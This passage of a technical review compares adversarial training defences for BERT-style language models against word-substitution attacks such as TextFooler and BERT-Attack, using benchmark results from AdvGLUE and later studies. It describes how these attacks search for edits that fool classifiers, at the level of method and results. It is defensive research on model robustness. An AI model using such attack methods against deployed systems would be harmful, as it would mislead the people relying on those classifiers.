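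FreeLB's results are almost the reverse of the predicted pattern. It lost 3.7 points on word-level attacks and gained on CheckList, ANLI and Adversarial SQuAD, which test understanding. A typical CheckList example is "I think this movie is perfect, but I used to think it was annoying." A model has to work out which opinion is current, and insensitivity to small shifts in the embeddings doesn't obviously help with that.

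The gain on Adversarial SQuAD, from 20 to 37 correct answers out of 57, may not reflect better understanding. AdvGLUE converts these examples to QNLI, where the task is to decide whether a sentence answers a question, and the correct label is "no" for all 57. A model can therefore score higher just by answering "no" more often. FreeLB also gained ten points on QNLI as a whole, where "no" is the more common label.

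InfoBERT was designed mainly to resist word substitution, but it did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning on word-level attacks. Its only large gains were on numerical reasoning and Adversarial SQuAD.

### How much could be chance

A different sample of test examples would have given somewhat different scores. For a model with accuracy $p$ on $n$ examples, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

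This is about 2.9 points for RTE and 6.6 for the 57 examples from Adversarial SQuAD. Combining the five tasks gives about 0.9 points for each AdvGLUE average, or about 1.3 for the difference between two models if their errors are independent. (The models answer the same questions, so the true figure is probably a little smaller.)

FreeLB's overall gain of 0.26 points is well within this range. SMART's gain of 3.5 points and FreeLB's gains on CheckList and Adversarial SQuAD are too large to attribute to the choice of examples. But the calculation doesn't account for variation between training runs. Each score comes from a single trained model, and the paper doesn't report how much the scores would change if the models were fine-tuned again with a different random seed.

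### Examples chosen because they fool RoBERTa

A larger problem, which ANLI shares, is that the examples are ones that particular models got wrong. Suppose an attack fools each of two models on half of all texts, and the two sets of failures are unrelated. The models are equally vulnerable, but on a test set made only from the first model's failures, the first scores zero and the second scores 50%.

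The surrogate models fail on every filtered example by design. The RoBERTa-large in the tables apparently differs from a surrogate only in its random seed, yet it gets 56% of the word-level examples right with no defence. SMART scores six points higher, but this could be because it fails on different texts from the surrogates, rather than on fewer texts overall.

The last row of the table of average scores shows the same problem. A program that never reads the text averages 50.1, about the same as RoBERTa and RoBERTa with FreeLB, because its mistakes are largely unrelated to the surrogates' mistakes. It is also perfectly robust in one sense, because no edit can change its answer.

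The team answered this objection with ELECTRA, which was pretrained differently. ELECTRA had the highest GLUE average of all the models, 93.2, but scored only 41.7 on AdvGLUE, well below RoBERTa. If being different from the surrogates were enough to do well, ELECTRA should have scored higher. SMART's results on BERT also support the team's answer, because BERT was a surrogate too and SMART lowered its score.

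This is good evidence that the examples expose some weaknesses many models share, but not that a model with a higher score is more robust. ELECTRA's shortfall comes entirely from MNLI and RTE, where it scored 17.4 and 23.0. It tied with RoBERTa on SST-2 and did better on QNLI and QQP.

### Later tests of robust training

On the official AdvGLUE leaderboard, the most recent entry is from July 2022, with a score of 65.45. Next comes CreAT, at 62.49, which is a later form of embedding-space training. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Adversarial Training on Contextualized Language Representation*, designed it because they found that ordinary adversarial shifts sometimes fool the final classifier while hardly changing the vectors that the rest of the network produces. CreAT therefore looks for a shift that does both:

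$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_F \leq \epsilon} \; \mathcal{D}\big[q(y \mid x),\, p(y \mid x+\delta)\big] - \tau\, \mathcal{S}\big[h(x),\, h(x+\delta)\big]$$

The first term measures how far the model's answer is from the true label. In the second, $h$ stands for the output vectors before the classifier and $\mathcal{S}$ is their cosine similarity, so a shift scores higher the more it changes these vectors. The number $\tau$ sets the balance between the two terms.

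Wu and colleagues also retested FreeLB, this time on BERT-base with five runs for each method. They used AdvGLUE's development set, which has 738 examples.

| Training of BERT-base | Average |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 35.4 |
| FreeLB in fine-tuning | 37.6 |
| Extra ordinary pretraining | 36.4 |
| Extra pretraining with CreAT | 39.1 |

FreeLB's gain of 2.2 points is more encouraging than the result on RoBERTa, and the repeated runs make a lucky seed less likely. But with so few examples, each average still has a sampling error of about 1.8 points. Most of the gain comes from QNLI, where FreeLB got about eight more of the 148 examples right, and RTE, where it got about four more of the 81 right. On SST-2 it did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning.

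CreAT's leaderboard entry, a DeBERTa-large, scored 1.6 points above the ordinary DeBERTa. It improved on SST-2, QNLI and QQP but lost seven points on RTE. Wu and colleagues give no result for a DeBERTa with the same extra pretraining but no embedding shifts. For BERT-base, extra pretraining alone raised the score by one point.

In *Exploiting the Layered Intrinsic Dimensionality of Deep Models for Practical Adversarial Training*, Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2024) tested FreeLB++, a FreeLB variant from Li, Xu and colleagues. It raised BERT's score on AdvGLUE from 39.5 to 42.5 and RoBERTa's from 27.5 to 37.1. They downloaded the undefended models, so the defence may not be the only difference. RoBERTa also starts twelve points below BERT here, whereas it was well ahead in the 2021 results, and such a low starting score leaves a lot of room for any change to the model to help.

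Their own method, SMAAT, did better than FreeLB++ on both models, reaching 45.1 and 39.6. It leaves the token embeddings unchanged and shifts the vector that summarises the text just before the classifier. So the improvement in these scores doesn't depend on making the model stable in embedding space.

### AdvGLUE++ and chat models

BERT and RoBERTa are poor surrogates for chat models, so *DecodingTrust* (2023) introduced AdvGLUE++ to test GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Its examples come from attacks on the open chat models Alpaca-7B, Vicuna-13B and StableVicuna-13B, so it is another static test set.

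*aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent set of results, from tests of 121 language models on safety, security and privacy. Its adversarial robustness score combines 576 examples from AdvGLUE with 38,054 from AdvGLUE++. Gemini 3 Flash scored highest among the leading models, with 77.2, followed by Gemma 4 31B with 75.2. GPT-5-mini scored 71.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 61.6.

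Larger models usually scored higher, up to a point. In the Qwen3.5 family, the score rose from 52.2 with 0.8 billion parameters to 65.1 with 4 billion and 69.8 with 27 billion, but was 69.2 with 122 billion.

One model's scores suggest that AdvGLUE++ is the harder part. *aiXamine* (2025), an earlier paper from the same project, gives ten scores for DeepSeek Chat. The first five are consistent with the sizes of AdvGLUE's development sets (91.36%, for example, is 74 of the 81 RTE examples) and average 76.8. The other five, presumably from AdvGLUE++, average 57.6. The 2026 paper lists the same combined score under the name DeepSeek-R1, so it's unclear which DeepSeek model was tested. For comparison, DeBERTa's accuracy on the AdvGLUE test set, averaged the same way, was 62.7.

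Some of the improvement since 2021 may come from training on the answers. The development set has long been public, and the AdvGLUE team released the test set with its labels in January 2024. Developers train chat models on huge amounts of internet text, which could easily include both.

A low score can also have causes other than attack. Deniz and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 8B scored 56.9 before it was fine-tuned on the output of DeepSeek-R1 and 2.6 afterwards. They argue that this training made the model overconfident and therefore sensitive to small changes in the text. But most of these tasks have only two possible answers, so random guessing would get around half the examples in them right. A score of 2.6 suggests that the model usually failed to give an answer in the required form. They don't report its accuracy on the unaltered versions of the same examples, which would show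 whether the alterations caused the low score.

*Decomposed Trust* (2025) tests language models compressed to save memory and reports how far their accuracy drops from the original examples to the AdvGLUE++ versions, which is a better measure for this purpose. In the 2021 figures, the equivalent drop from GLUE to AdvGLUE was 41.2 points for RoBERTa, 38.9 with SMART, 41.8 with FreeLB and 43.0 with InfoBERT. By this measure, FreeLB made RoBERTa very slightly worse, because it raised accuracy more on ordinary text than on attacked text.

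Deniz and colleagues list no models trained with FreeLB, SMART, ALUM or InfoBERT. The retests of embedding-space training on AdvGLUE all used BERT, RoBERTa or DeBERTa, so the high scores of recent chat models don't show whether this training would help them.

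## Results when the trained model itself is attacked

AdvGLUE and ANLI reuse texts that fooled other models, so a model can do well on them by making different mistakes. An attack on the trained model itself searches for that model's own mistakes, as a real attacker would. In these tests, FreeLB makes BERT clearly harder to fool, but the attacks usually still succeed on more than half of the texts. Two later variants protect BERT much better against word swaps. One searches further for a damaging shift in the embeddings, and the other mainly trains for longer.

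### TextFooler examples made for undefended models

The InfoBERT paper includes a TextFooler test that looks like a direct attack but isn't one. Wang and colleagues took 1,000 examples each from the entailment datasets SNLI and MNLI, and ran TextFooler on them against an ordinary BERT-large and an ordinary RoBERTa-large. They then gave the resulting texts to models trained with FreeLB or InfoBERT. The attack never responded to either defence, so this is another static test set. These are the accuracies on the SNLI texts:

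| Model | Training | Texts made to fool BERT | Texts made to fool RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | Ordinary | 0.0 | 44.9 |
| BERT-large | FreeLB | 46.6 | 50.5 |
| BERT-large | InfoBERT | 36.7 | 45.4 |
| BERT-large | InfoBERT with FreeLB | 50.8 | 52.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | Ordinary | 56.6 | 19.4 |
| RoBERTa-large | FreeLB | 60.4 | 41.2 |
| RoBERTa-large | InfoBERT | 59.8 | 42.5 |
| RoBERTa-large | InfoBERT with FreeLB | 62.3 | 43.4 |

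On the texts TextFooler made to fool BERT, FreeLB raised BERT's accuracy from zero to 46.6%. But RoBERTa scored 56.6% on the same texts with no defence, so a model can avoid many of these errors just because TextFooler attacked a different model.

FreeLB added only 5.6 points to BERT on texts made to fool RoBERTa, and 3.8 to RoBERTa on texts made to fool BERT. InfoBERT without FreeLB added 0.5 and 3.2 points, respectively. These smaller gains are a better guide to what the training achieves, because neither the ordinary nor the trained model was the target. On MNLI, FreeLB likewise added 60 points to BERT on texts aimed at BERT, but 7 on texts aimed at RoBERTa.

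### Eleven defences under the same attacks

In *Searching for an Effective Defender*, Li and colleagues fine-tuned BERT with eleven defences on AG News, whose news articles average 44 words, and IMDB, whose film reviews average 208. They then attacked every trained model directly with TextFooler, TextBugger and BERT-Attack on 1,000 random test texts, keeping the limits on the attacker the same throughout.

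The next table gives clean accuracy and accuracy under attack for most of the methods. SAFER and RanMASK average the model's output over many randomly altered copies of each text, which SAFER makes by swapping synonyms and RanMASK by hiding words. FreeLB++ is Li and colleagues' variant of FreeLB.

| Training | AG News, clean | TextFooler | TextBugger | BERT-Attack | IMDB, clean | TextFooler | TextBugger | BERT-Attack |
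|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.5 | 19.1 | 23.5 | 27.2 | 92.1 | 10.3 | 5.3 | 5.8 |
| Attacked texts added to the data | 94.4 | 38.6 | 43.3 | 42.9 | 91.9 | 19.0 | 16.1 | 7.4 |
| PGD | 94.7 | 24.8 | 26.7 | 39.4 | 93.2 | 26.0 | 18.9 | 21.0 |
| FreeLB | 94.7 | 31.6 | 32.9 | 43.9 | 93.0 | 29.4 | 22.9 | 21.7 |
| TA-VAT | 94.8 | 31.0 | 34.2 | 45.0 | 93.0 | 28.2 | 22.8 | 19.2 |
| InfoBERT | 95.1 | 31.8 | 36.3 | 42.4 | 92.0 | 19.2 | 12.7 | 11.3 |
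| ASCC | 92.3 | 28.2 | 37.0 | 32.7 | 87.8 | 19.4 | 14.1 | 11.0 |
| SAFER | 94.3 | 31.8 | 41.2 | 39.3 | 91.5 | 39.5 | 40.0 | 38.5 |
| RanMASK | 91.7 | 37.9 | 45.0 | 49.5 | 92.3 | 22.0 | 18.0 | 36.0 |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1 | 51.5 | 55.9 | 41.8 | 93.2 | 45.3 | 42.9 | 39.9 |

FreeLB, PGD and TA-VAT all improved BERT's accuracy under every attack without lowering its clean accuracy. FreeLB raised accuracy under TextFooler by 12.5 points on AG News and 19.1 points on IMDB. It therefore protected against edits not used in training, though TextFooler still succeeded on about two thirds of the texts in both datasets.

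With 1,000 texts, each accuracy under attack has a sampling error of about 1.5 points, so a difference of a point or two between methods is weak evidence that one is better. FreeLB, TA-VAT and InfoBERT are therefore effectively tied under TextFooler on AG News. On IMDB, InfoBERT's accuracy under attack was much lower than that of the other two.

FreeLB++ did best under TextFooler and TextBugger on both datasets, and it was the only method to stay above 50% accuracy on AG News under any attack. TextFooler also made more queries when attacking it, averaging 1,026 per IMDB review compared with 488 for an ordinary BERT.

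FreeLB++ loses its advantage over FreeLB under BERT-Attack on AG News, where it scored 41.8% and FreeLB scored 43.9%. That gap could easily be chance, and RanMASK beat both. Under the same attack on IMDB, FreeLB++ beat FreeLB by 18 points, so the AG News result is hard to explain by BERT-Attack's ability to substitute words that fit the sentence but aren't synonyms.

#### Defences that use a synonym list

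ASCC did far better in its original tests than in the table. Li and colleagues gave defenders a different synonym list from the attacker's, because a defender can't choose which synonyms an attacker will use. About 70% of the words in the defender's list still appeared in the attacker's, and the attacker's list covered 73% of those words' synonyms.

Defences that use a synonym list were more accurate under TextFooler on AG News when they trained on the attacker's own list. ASCC rose from 28.2% to 39.0%, DNE from 28.7% to 44.9% and SAFER from 31.8% to 46.6%. These defences evidently lose much of their advantage when their list differs from the attacker's. FreeLB++, which uses no list, scored 51.5%.

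#### The same gains in a later test

In *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations*, Hoang, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tested FreeLB and InfoBERT as baselines for their defence, which adds random noise inside the model when it processes a text. They followed Li and colleagues' rules for the attacks and also used 1,000 texts from each dataset.

Under TextFooler on AG News, FreeLB's gain over ordinary training is nearly the same in the two studies, although both models were more accurate in the later one. Their BERT had an accuracy of 36.8% with ordinary training and 49.9% with FreeLB, a gain of 13.1 percentage points. In the earlier comparison, accuracy rose from 19.1% to 31.6%, a gain of 12.5 points. The table gives these gains, with the 2021 figures from Li and colleagues and the 2023 figures from Hoang and colleagues.

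| Dataset | Attack | BERT (2021) | BERT (2023) | RoBERTa-base (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | TextFooler | 12.5 | 13.1 | 11.0 |
| AG News | TextBugger | 9.4 | 12.1 | 12.1 |
| AG News | BERT-Attack | 16.7 | 5.5 | 10.9 |
| IMDB | TextFooler | 19.1 | 17.0 | 18.4 |
| IMDB | TextBugger | 17.6 | 16.6 | 18.5 |
| IMDB | BERT-Attack | 15.9 | 12.9 | 14.9 |

The gains are consistent across two research groups and two models, except for BERT-Attack on AG News. Accuracy under attack evidently depends on details that the shared rules don't specify, so a figure like 49.9% means little without the ordinary model's score for comparison.

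InfoBERT's gains varied more between tests. Under TextFooler, it gained 12.7 points on AG News and 8.9 on IMDB in the 2021 test, compared with 10.7 and 13.4 in the 2023 test.

### Larger radii and more steps

FreeLB++ drops the projection that FreeLB uses to pull the shift back inside the radius. It also takes more steps along the gradient, 30 on AG News and 10 on IMDB, compared with two or three in FreeLB.

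Dropping the projection doesn't make the shift unlimited. Each step has a fixed length $\alpha$, so after $t$ steps

$$\|\delta_t\|_F \leq \|\delta_0\|_F + t\alpha$$

and the number of steps takes over the job of the radius. With the step sizes that Zhu and colleagues used on most GLUE tasks, 0.025 to 0.15, thirty steps in a straight line would cover a distance of between 0.75 and 4.5. Swapping a moderately common word for a near neighbour in BERT moves the text by about 1.2, so FreeLB++ may well search far enough to reach some real edits.

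To see how much the limit matters, Li and colleagues trained models with three different radii and with none:

| Method | Radius | Clean accuracy | Under TextFooler | Under BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.01 | 94.9 | 21.8 | 31.5 |
| PGD | 0.1 | 95.3 | 43.6 | 45.1 |
| PGD | 1 | 95.2 | 45.2 | 45.3 |
| PGD | None | 95.2 | 45.2 | 45.3 |
| FreeLB | 0.01 | 95.4 | 30.5 | 43.6 |
| FreeLB | 0.1 | 95.5 | 36.1 | 40.0 |
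| FreeLB | 1 | 94.9 | 45.8 | 42.5 |
| FreeLB | None | 94.9 | 45.8 | 42.5 |

With PGD, raising the radius from 0.01 to 0.1 doubled accuracy under TextFooler, and raising it further added little. FreeLB's accuracy under TextFooler rose more gradually. Li and colleagues conclude that accuracy rises with the radius both with and without an attack, but FreeLB's results support this only under TextFooler. Its clean accuracy was slightly lower at the largest radius, and its accuracy under BERT-Attack fell and then partly recovered as the radius increased.

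The results for a radius of 1 and for no radius are identical because the steps were too few and too short for any shift to reach a length of 1. The row labelled 1 therefore covers only shifts shorter than that.

#### Whether 0.01 is FreeLB's usual radius

Li and colleagues call a radius of 0.01 typical and cite the FreeLB paper for it. But that paper uses a radius between 0.15 and 0.6 on eight of the nine GLUE tasks, and 0.01 only on the very small dataset WNLI.

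The simplest explanation for the gap between the two papers' limits is that 0.01 is much smaller than the radius FreeLB normally uses. The papers seem to use the same units, since both define the limit as the Frobenius norm of the shift to the whole text. Li and colleagues also describe it in passing as a limit around every word embedding. Under that reading, 44 tokens could each move by 0.01, but the total shift would be at most $0.01 \times \sqrt{44} \approx 0.07$, still less than half of FreeLB's smallest usual radius. A limit of 0.01 on each embedding coordinate would allow a total of about 1.8, which is far too large to match, and neither paper's formula defines the limit that way.

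In the comparison of eleven defences, FreeLB scored 31.6% under TextFooler on AG News, close to its 30.5% at a radius of 0.01. PGD's 24.8% is also closest to its result at 0.01. If Li and colleagues used that radius in the comparison, they tested both methods at a much weaker setting than the published ones. Some of the gain from FreeLB++ would then come from removing an unusually tight limit.

The extra steps also seem to help. FreeLB without a radius scored 45.8% in the radius experiment, and FreeLB++ with 30 steps scored 51.5%.

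More steps improved accuracy only up to a point. Accuracy under attack peaked at 30 steps for FreeLB and 10 for PGD, while clean accuracy peaked at 5 for both. Li and colleagues suggest that too large a shift no longer resembles the original text, so training on it teaches the model the wrong thing. FreeLB may tolerate more steps because it trains on every intermediate shift, including the mild early ones, whereas PGD trains only on the last.

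Thirty steps are expensive, and an update with FreeLB++ on AG News costs about thirty times as much as an ordinary one.

### One-step shifts and longer training

Yang, Liu and He (2025), in *Synonym-unaware Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks*, got larger gains with one step per update. They noticed that extra steps hardly change the direction of the shift. On 1,000 IMDB reviews, the shifts from one step and from several steps had the same sign in more than 90% of entries, compared with 50% expected by chance. Shifts for the same review in successive passes through the data had the same sign in 77% to 97% of entries.

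Their method, Fast Adversarial Training (FAT), therefore takes a single step and starts it from a point suggested by the previous pass:

$$\delta_0 = \frac{u \odot \mathrm{sign}(\delta')}{\sqrt{nd}}, \qquad \delta = \delta_0 + \epsilon\,\frac{g(\delta_0)}{\|g(\delta_0)\|_2}$$

Here $\delta'$ is the shift used for the same text last time, $n$ is the number of words, and $d$ is the number of entries in an embedding. $u$ is a set of random numbers between 0 and 0.05, and $\odot$ means multiplying them entry by entry with the signs. The step length $\epsilon$ is 0.2. The starting shift is about 0.03 long, so nearly all of the final shift lies along the gradient, unlike in FreeLB's published settings.

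A single step also saves time, because PGD with five steps needs six backward passes for each text and FAT needs two. FAT can therefore run 30 epochs (complete passes through the data) in the time PGD takes to run 10. Yang and colleagues tested BERT on 800 texts from each of four datasets, using the default settings of the TextAttack library instead of the limits in the 2021 comparison. The table shows accuracy under TextFooler.

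| Dataset | Ordinary | PGD, 10 epochs | FAT, 10 epochs | FAT, 30 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 24.5 | 26.3 | 37.8 | 70.8 |
| AG News | 20.5 | 37.2 | 37.1 | 62.3 |
| QNLI | 5.3 | 28.1 | 29.1 | 48.3 |
| DBpedia | 19.0 | 66.5 | – | 92.0 |

FAT's clean accuracy was about the same as ordinary fine-tuning's on all four datasets. The results under BERT-Attack and TextBugger were similar to those under TextFooler, with gains of 21 to 53 points over ordinary fine-tuning.

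Most of FAT's lead comes from longer training. After 10 epochs it had no real advantage over PGD on AG News or QNLI. When Yang and colleagues trained PGD for 30 epochs on IMDB, using three times as much computation as FAT, it came close to matching FAT. They point out that clean accuracy stops improving after a few epochs, while robustness keeps rising long after. Researchers who stop training when accuracy levels off would therefore underestimate how robust training on shifted embeddings can make a model.

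Starting from the previous shift made less difference. Compared with a random start, it raised accuracy by 1.2 to 3.5 points under TextFooler, but on AG News it slightly lowered accuracy under the other two attacks. With 800 texts, differences this small could be due to chance.

The comparison lacks an ordinary BERT trained for 30 epochs, so it doesn't show how much of the gain requires shifted embeddings. That control would be useful because Flooding-X, a baseline that stops the training loss from falling to zero but doesn't shift embeddings, reached 40.5% on IMDB, well above PGD's 26.3%. On DBpedia, however, PGD scored 66.5% and Flooding-X 28.6%, so shifting embeddings does seem to add something that this kind of regularisation doesn't.

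Yang and colleagues copied most of their BERT baselines from the earlier paper on Flooding-X. FAT's lead was smaller when they ran all the methods themselves, with RoBERTa-base on IMDB:

| Training of RoBERTa-base | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 14.5 | 5.6 | 25.5 |
| PGD | 49.4 | 36.5 | 46.8 |
| InfoBERT | 59.0 | 47.5 | 65.9 |
| TA-VAT | 66.8 | 51.1 | 71.1 |
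| FAT | 74.4 | 55.1 | 76.8 |

On RoBERTa, TA-VAT trails FAT by about 8 points under TextFooler, compared with 43 on BERT. The older methods also did well on RoBERTa. TA-VAT raised its accuracy under TextFooler by 52 points, nearly three times the gain on BERT in the 2021 comparison.

#### A radius smaller than a word swap

Yang and colleagues tried seven values of $\epsilon$ from 0.1 to 1. Accuracy under TextFooler was highest at 0.2 and changed little up to 0.4. Above 0.4, both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack fell, most sharply on QNLI.

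The best value is well within FreeLB's published range, but only about a sixth of the length of a typical word swap in BERT's embedding space. The swaps that FAT resists are therefore mostly outside the region it trains on. This is the clearest evidence so far that stability near the original text can extend to more distant real edits.

#### White-box and sentence-level attacks

FAT held up less well against GBDA, an attack with full access to the model that uses gradients to adjust the probabilities of the words it puts in the text. Under this attack, an ordinary BERT's accuracy was 0.4% on both IMDB and AG News, and 16.3% on QNLI. FAT raised these figures to 46.8%, 26.5% and 42.3%. These are large gains, but the FAT-trained model still misclassified nearly three quarters of the AG News texts, whereas TextFooler had succeeded against it on only 38%. Flooding-X did worse than FAT on IMDB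 and AG News but better on QNLI, where it scored 47.8%.

FAT gave almost no protection against MAYA, an attack that rephrases parts of sentences as well as swapping words. On 600 IMDB reviews, accuracy under attack was 4.3% with ordinary fine-tuning, 8.8% with FAT and 9.3% with Flooding-X. Rephrasing usually changes the number and order of the tokens, and training on embedding shifts doesn't cover such changes.

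### Training on edited text instead

An alternative to shifting embeddings is to train on the kind of edited text an attacker would submit. Early attempts at this achieved little. Ivgi and Berant (2021), in *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training*, suggest this was because researchers usually attacked a finished model, added the resulting texts to the training data, and retrained only once. The retrained model has different weaknesses, which those texts no longer target.

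Ivgi and Berant instead generated new edited texts at every training step, so that the attacks matched the model as it changed. Even choosing the edits at random improved robustness more than the usual procedure did, and training was about ten times faster because there was no search. Searching for the most damaging edits at each step took longer but significantly improved robustness on three datasets. To find these edits, they designed an attack based on best-first search, which explores the most promising partial edits first.

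A second approach is to make the search faster. In *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (2021), Yoo and Qi introduced A2T, an attack fast enough to use during training. It picks the words whose embeddings have the largest loss gradients and replaces them with synonyms from a counter-fitted table. Yoo and Qi report that training with A2T made models more robust to several other attacks, and that it could also improve accuracy on ordinary text and on text from new sources.

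#### Text edits and embedding shifts compared

Altinisik and colleagues compared the two kinds of training on the same BERT model. They also included two methods that add altered text without using an attack: SSMBA, which hides some words and has a language model fill them in, and back-translation, which translates a text into another language and back.

The experiments tested every model against four attacks: TextFooler, A2T, BAE (which masks words and replaces them with BERT's predictions) and PSO (which takes substitutes from a database of word meanings). Only the models trained with A2T and its variant were tested against the kind of attack used in their training. The figures below are attack success rates on IMDB, in percent, so lower is better.

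| What BERT trained on | TextFooler | A2T | BAE | PSO | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 80.6 | 59.5 | 68.8 | 46.4 | 63.8 |
| A2T edits | 86.5 | 51.1 | 65.0 | 35.3 | 59.5 |
| Edits from a variant of A2T | 65.3 | 43.7 | 52.5 | 35.4 | 49.2 |
| BERT-Attack edits | 72.8 | 49.4 | 57.9 | 30.2 | 52.6 |
| SSMBA text | 81.3 | 59.2 | 61.5 | 41.8 | 61.0 |
| Back-translated text | 45.9 | 36.4 | 41.4 | 42.8 | 41.6 |
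| Embedding shifts, PGD | 94.7 | 43.0 | 61.0 | 66.2 | 66.2 |
| Embedding shifts, output penalty | 91.5 | 56.9 | 66.5 | 70.8 | 71.4 |

All three models trained on attack edits did better on average than the two trained on embedding shifts. The gap was much smaller on a second dataset of short film-review snippets. There, attacks succeeded on average 62.0% of the time after ordinary training, 56% to 57% after training on attack edits, and 60.5% and 61.5% after the two kinds of embedding training.

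Altinisik and colleagues conclude that text-edit training is indispensable for language models. But the best result on IMDB came from back-translation, which involves no attack. They attribute this to the length of the reviews, which allows many different paraphrases. Training on A2T edits also made TextFooler slightly more successful on IMDB, although both attacks use counter-fitted synonyms. Training against one attack therefore doesn't always protect against another.

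The low ranking of embedding training probably has a lot to do with the radius, which was only 0.003. Li and colleagues found that PGD gave little protection even at 0.01. Altinisik and colleagues also trained for 4 epochs, and FAT did far better after 30 than after 10. Their experiment is good evidence that very small shifts and short training don't protect BERT, but it says little about the settings that worked best elsewhere. (They describe 0.003 as a limit on the length of the shift. Their algorithm also mentions clipping to $\pm\epsilon$, and if this applied to each number separately, a 20-token text could move by up to 0.37, which would make the radius a much weaker explanation.)

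Embedding training did well against one attack, A2T. On the short snippets, A2T succeeded against the PGD model 20.9% of the time, compared with 27.6% against the model trained on A2T's own edits. This may overstate the PGD model's robustness. A2T uses gradients to choose which words to replace, and embedding training tends to shrink those gradients, so the attack may have chosen worse words. TextFooler, which tests each word by deleting it, succeeded against the PGD model 87.8% of the time.

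#### The output penalty and the neurons

The last row of the table refers to a method much like SMART, which penalises changes in the model's output. Altinisik and colleagues illustrate its effect with a model that has a single adjustable number $\theta$ and predicts $y$ as $\theta x$. If every input shifts by a fixed amount $\delta$, the best value becomes

$$\theta = \frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sum_i (x_i^2 + \delta^2)}$$

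The penalty introduces the $\delta^2$, which pulls $\theta$ towards zero. This makes the output respond less to every change in the input, including changes that matter.

To find out why embedding training improved clean accuracy, they trained BERT to label parts of speech, found the five neurons most associated with each one, and listed the words that activated those neurons most. If a neuron has specialised in adjectives, for example, most of its words should be adjectives. Across the eight parts of speech they report, the number of words that matched their neuron's part of speech was 33 of 71 (46%) with ordinary training, 40 of 76 (53%) with the output penalty and 48 of 73 (66%) with PGD.

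The pattern varies by part of speech. PGD raised the share for adjectives from 2 in 15 to 6 in 10, but for past-tense verbs it fell from 5 in 5 to none. When Altinisik and colleagues used only the ten top-ranked neurons to predict the part of speech, PGD scored 35.3%, hardly better than the 34.2% for ordinary training. The analysis explains at most part of the accuracy gains, and it doesn't address robustness, since the same kind of training made BERT easier for TextFooler to fool.

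#### Cost and accuracy

Training on edited text is slow when it involves a search. Fine-tuning BERT on IMDB for 4 epochs took Altinisik and colleagues 79 minutes with ordinary training, 158 with PGD, 211 with back-translation and about 1,600 with A2T. Embedding training takes longer with more steps, though, and FreeLB++ with 30 steps would lose most or all of its speed advantage.

Text-edit training also lowered accuracy on ordinary text, which conflicts with some of Yoo and Qi's results. After training on the short film-review snippets, the ordinary BERT classified 87.1% of Yelp reviews correctly, compared with 83.6% for the A2T model, 80.4% for the BERT-Attack model and 88.2% for the PGD model. Altinisik and colleagues think accuracy fell because some edits change a text's meaning, which makes its label wrong.

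Li and colleagues compared both kinds of training at a less extreme radius, and neither was consistently better. Under TextFooler on AG News, adding attacked texts to the data beat FreeLB, which was trained without examples of the attack, by 38.6% to 31.6%. On IMDB, FreeLB won by 29.4% to 19.0%. A long review can be edited in far more ways than a short article, so a fixed set of attacked texts covers a smaller share of the possible edits. FreeLB++ beat training on attacked texts on both datasets under TextFooler and TextBugger, but Li and colleagues did not compare it with methods that generate new edits at every training step.

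Zhao and Mao's 2023 method combines embedding-space and word-substitution training by using a harmful shift in embedding space to choose real replacement words.

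## How attack rules and adaptive testing change the result

Four papers report the accuracy of an ordinary fine-tuned BERT on AG News under TextFooler as 12.5%, 19.1%, 20.5% and 36.8%. The gap between the lowest and highest figures is about twice FreeLB's gain on this dataset, so a score under attack means little without the rules the attacker had to follow.

Let $R(x)$ be the set of texts that the rules allow an attacker to submit in place of $x$, including $x$ itself. A test tries to measure

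$$A(R) = \Pr\big[f(x') = y \;\text{ for every }\; x' \in R(x)\big]$$

An attack tries only some of the texts in $R(x)$, so a weak search overstates robustness by missing texts that would make the model fail. Loose rules understate robustness, because $R(x)$ then includes texts whose right answer is no longer $y$, and the model is marked wrong for answering them correctly. Rules that exclude edits a real attacker would make, such as paraphrases, overstate robustness.

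### The four limits in the main comparison

Li and colleagues set four limits on the attacker when they compared eleven defences:

| Limit | AG News | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest sentence similarity to the original | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Most candidates for each word | 50 | 50 |
| Most words changed | 30%, about 13 in an average article | 10%, about 21 in an average review |
| Most queries to the model | 50 per word, about 2,200 | 50 per word, about 10,400 |

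They chose the limits on how many candidates an attack could try and how many words it could change by running five attacks on an ordinary BERT at a range of settings. Accuracy fell as the number of candidates grew, but fell little further beyond 50.

The share of words an attacker may change has a much larger effect. In *TextGrad*, Hou, Jia and colleagues (2022) varied this share in attacks on an ordinary BERT that classifies film-review sentences from SST-2. In a 20-word sentence, a 5% limit allows one change and a 30% limit allows six. The table gives attack success rates in percent, with their own attack in the last row.

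| Attack | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 14.6 | 42.7 | 62.8 | 75.4 | 82.8 | 86.7 |
| BERT-Attack | 19.4 | 44.0 | 72.4 | 84.9 | 86.4 | 92.0 |
| BAE | 20.1 | 53.6 | 70.5 | 81.3 | 86.6 | 89.0 |
| TextGrad | 31.6 | 56.8 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 93.5 | 95.8 |

The same model withstands TextFooler on 85% of the sentences at one end of the table and 13% at the other.

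The query limit rarely affects a greedy attack. TextFooler averaged 317 queries per AG News article against the ordinary BERT and 419 against FreeLB++, far below the 2,200 allowed. But the limit handicaps slower, more thorough searches. Two of these did badly within the limit in Li and colleagues' preliminary experiments. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Alzantot and colleagues' genetic attack averaged 3,226 queries on film-review snippets of about 20 words, for which the formula would allow about 1,000.

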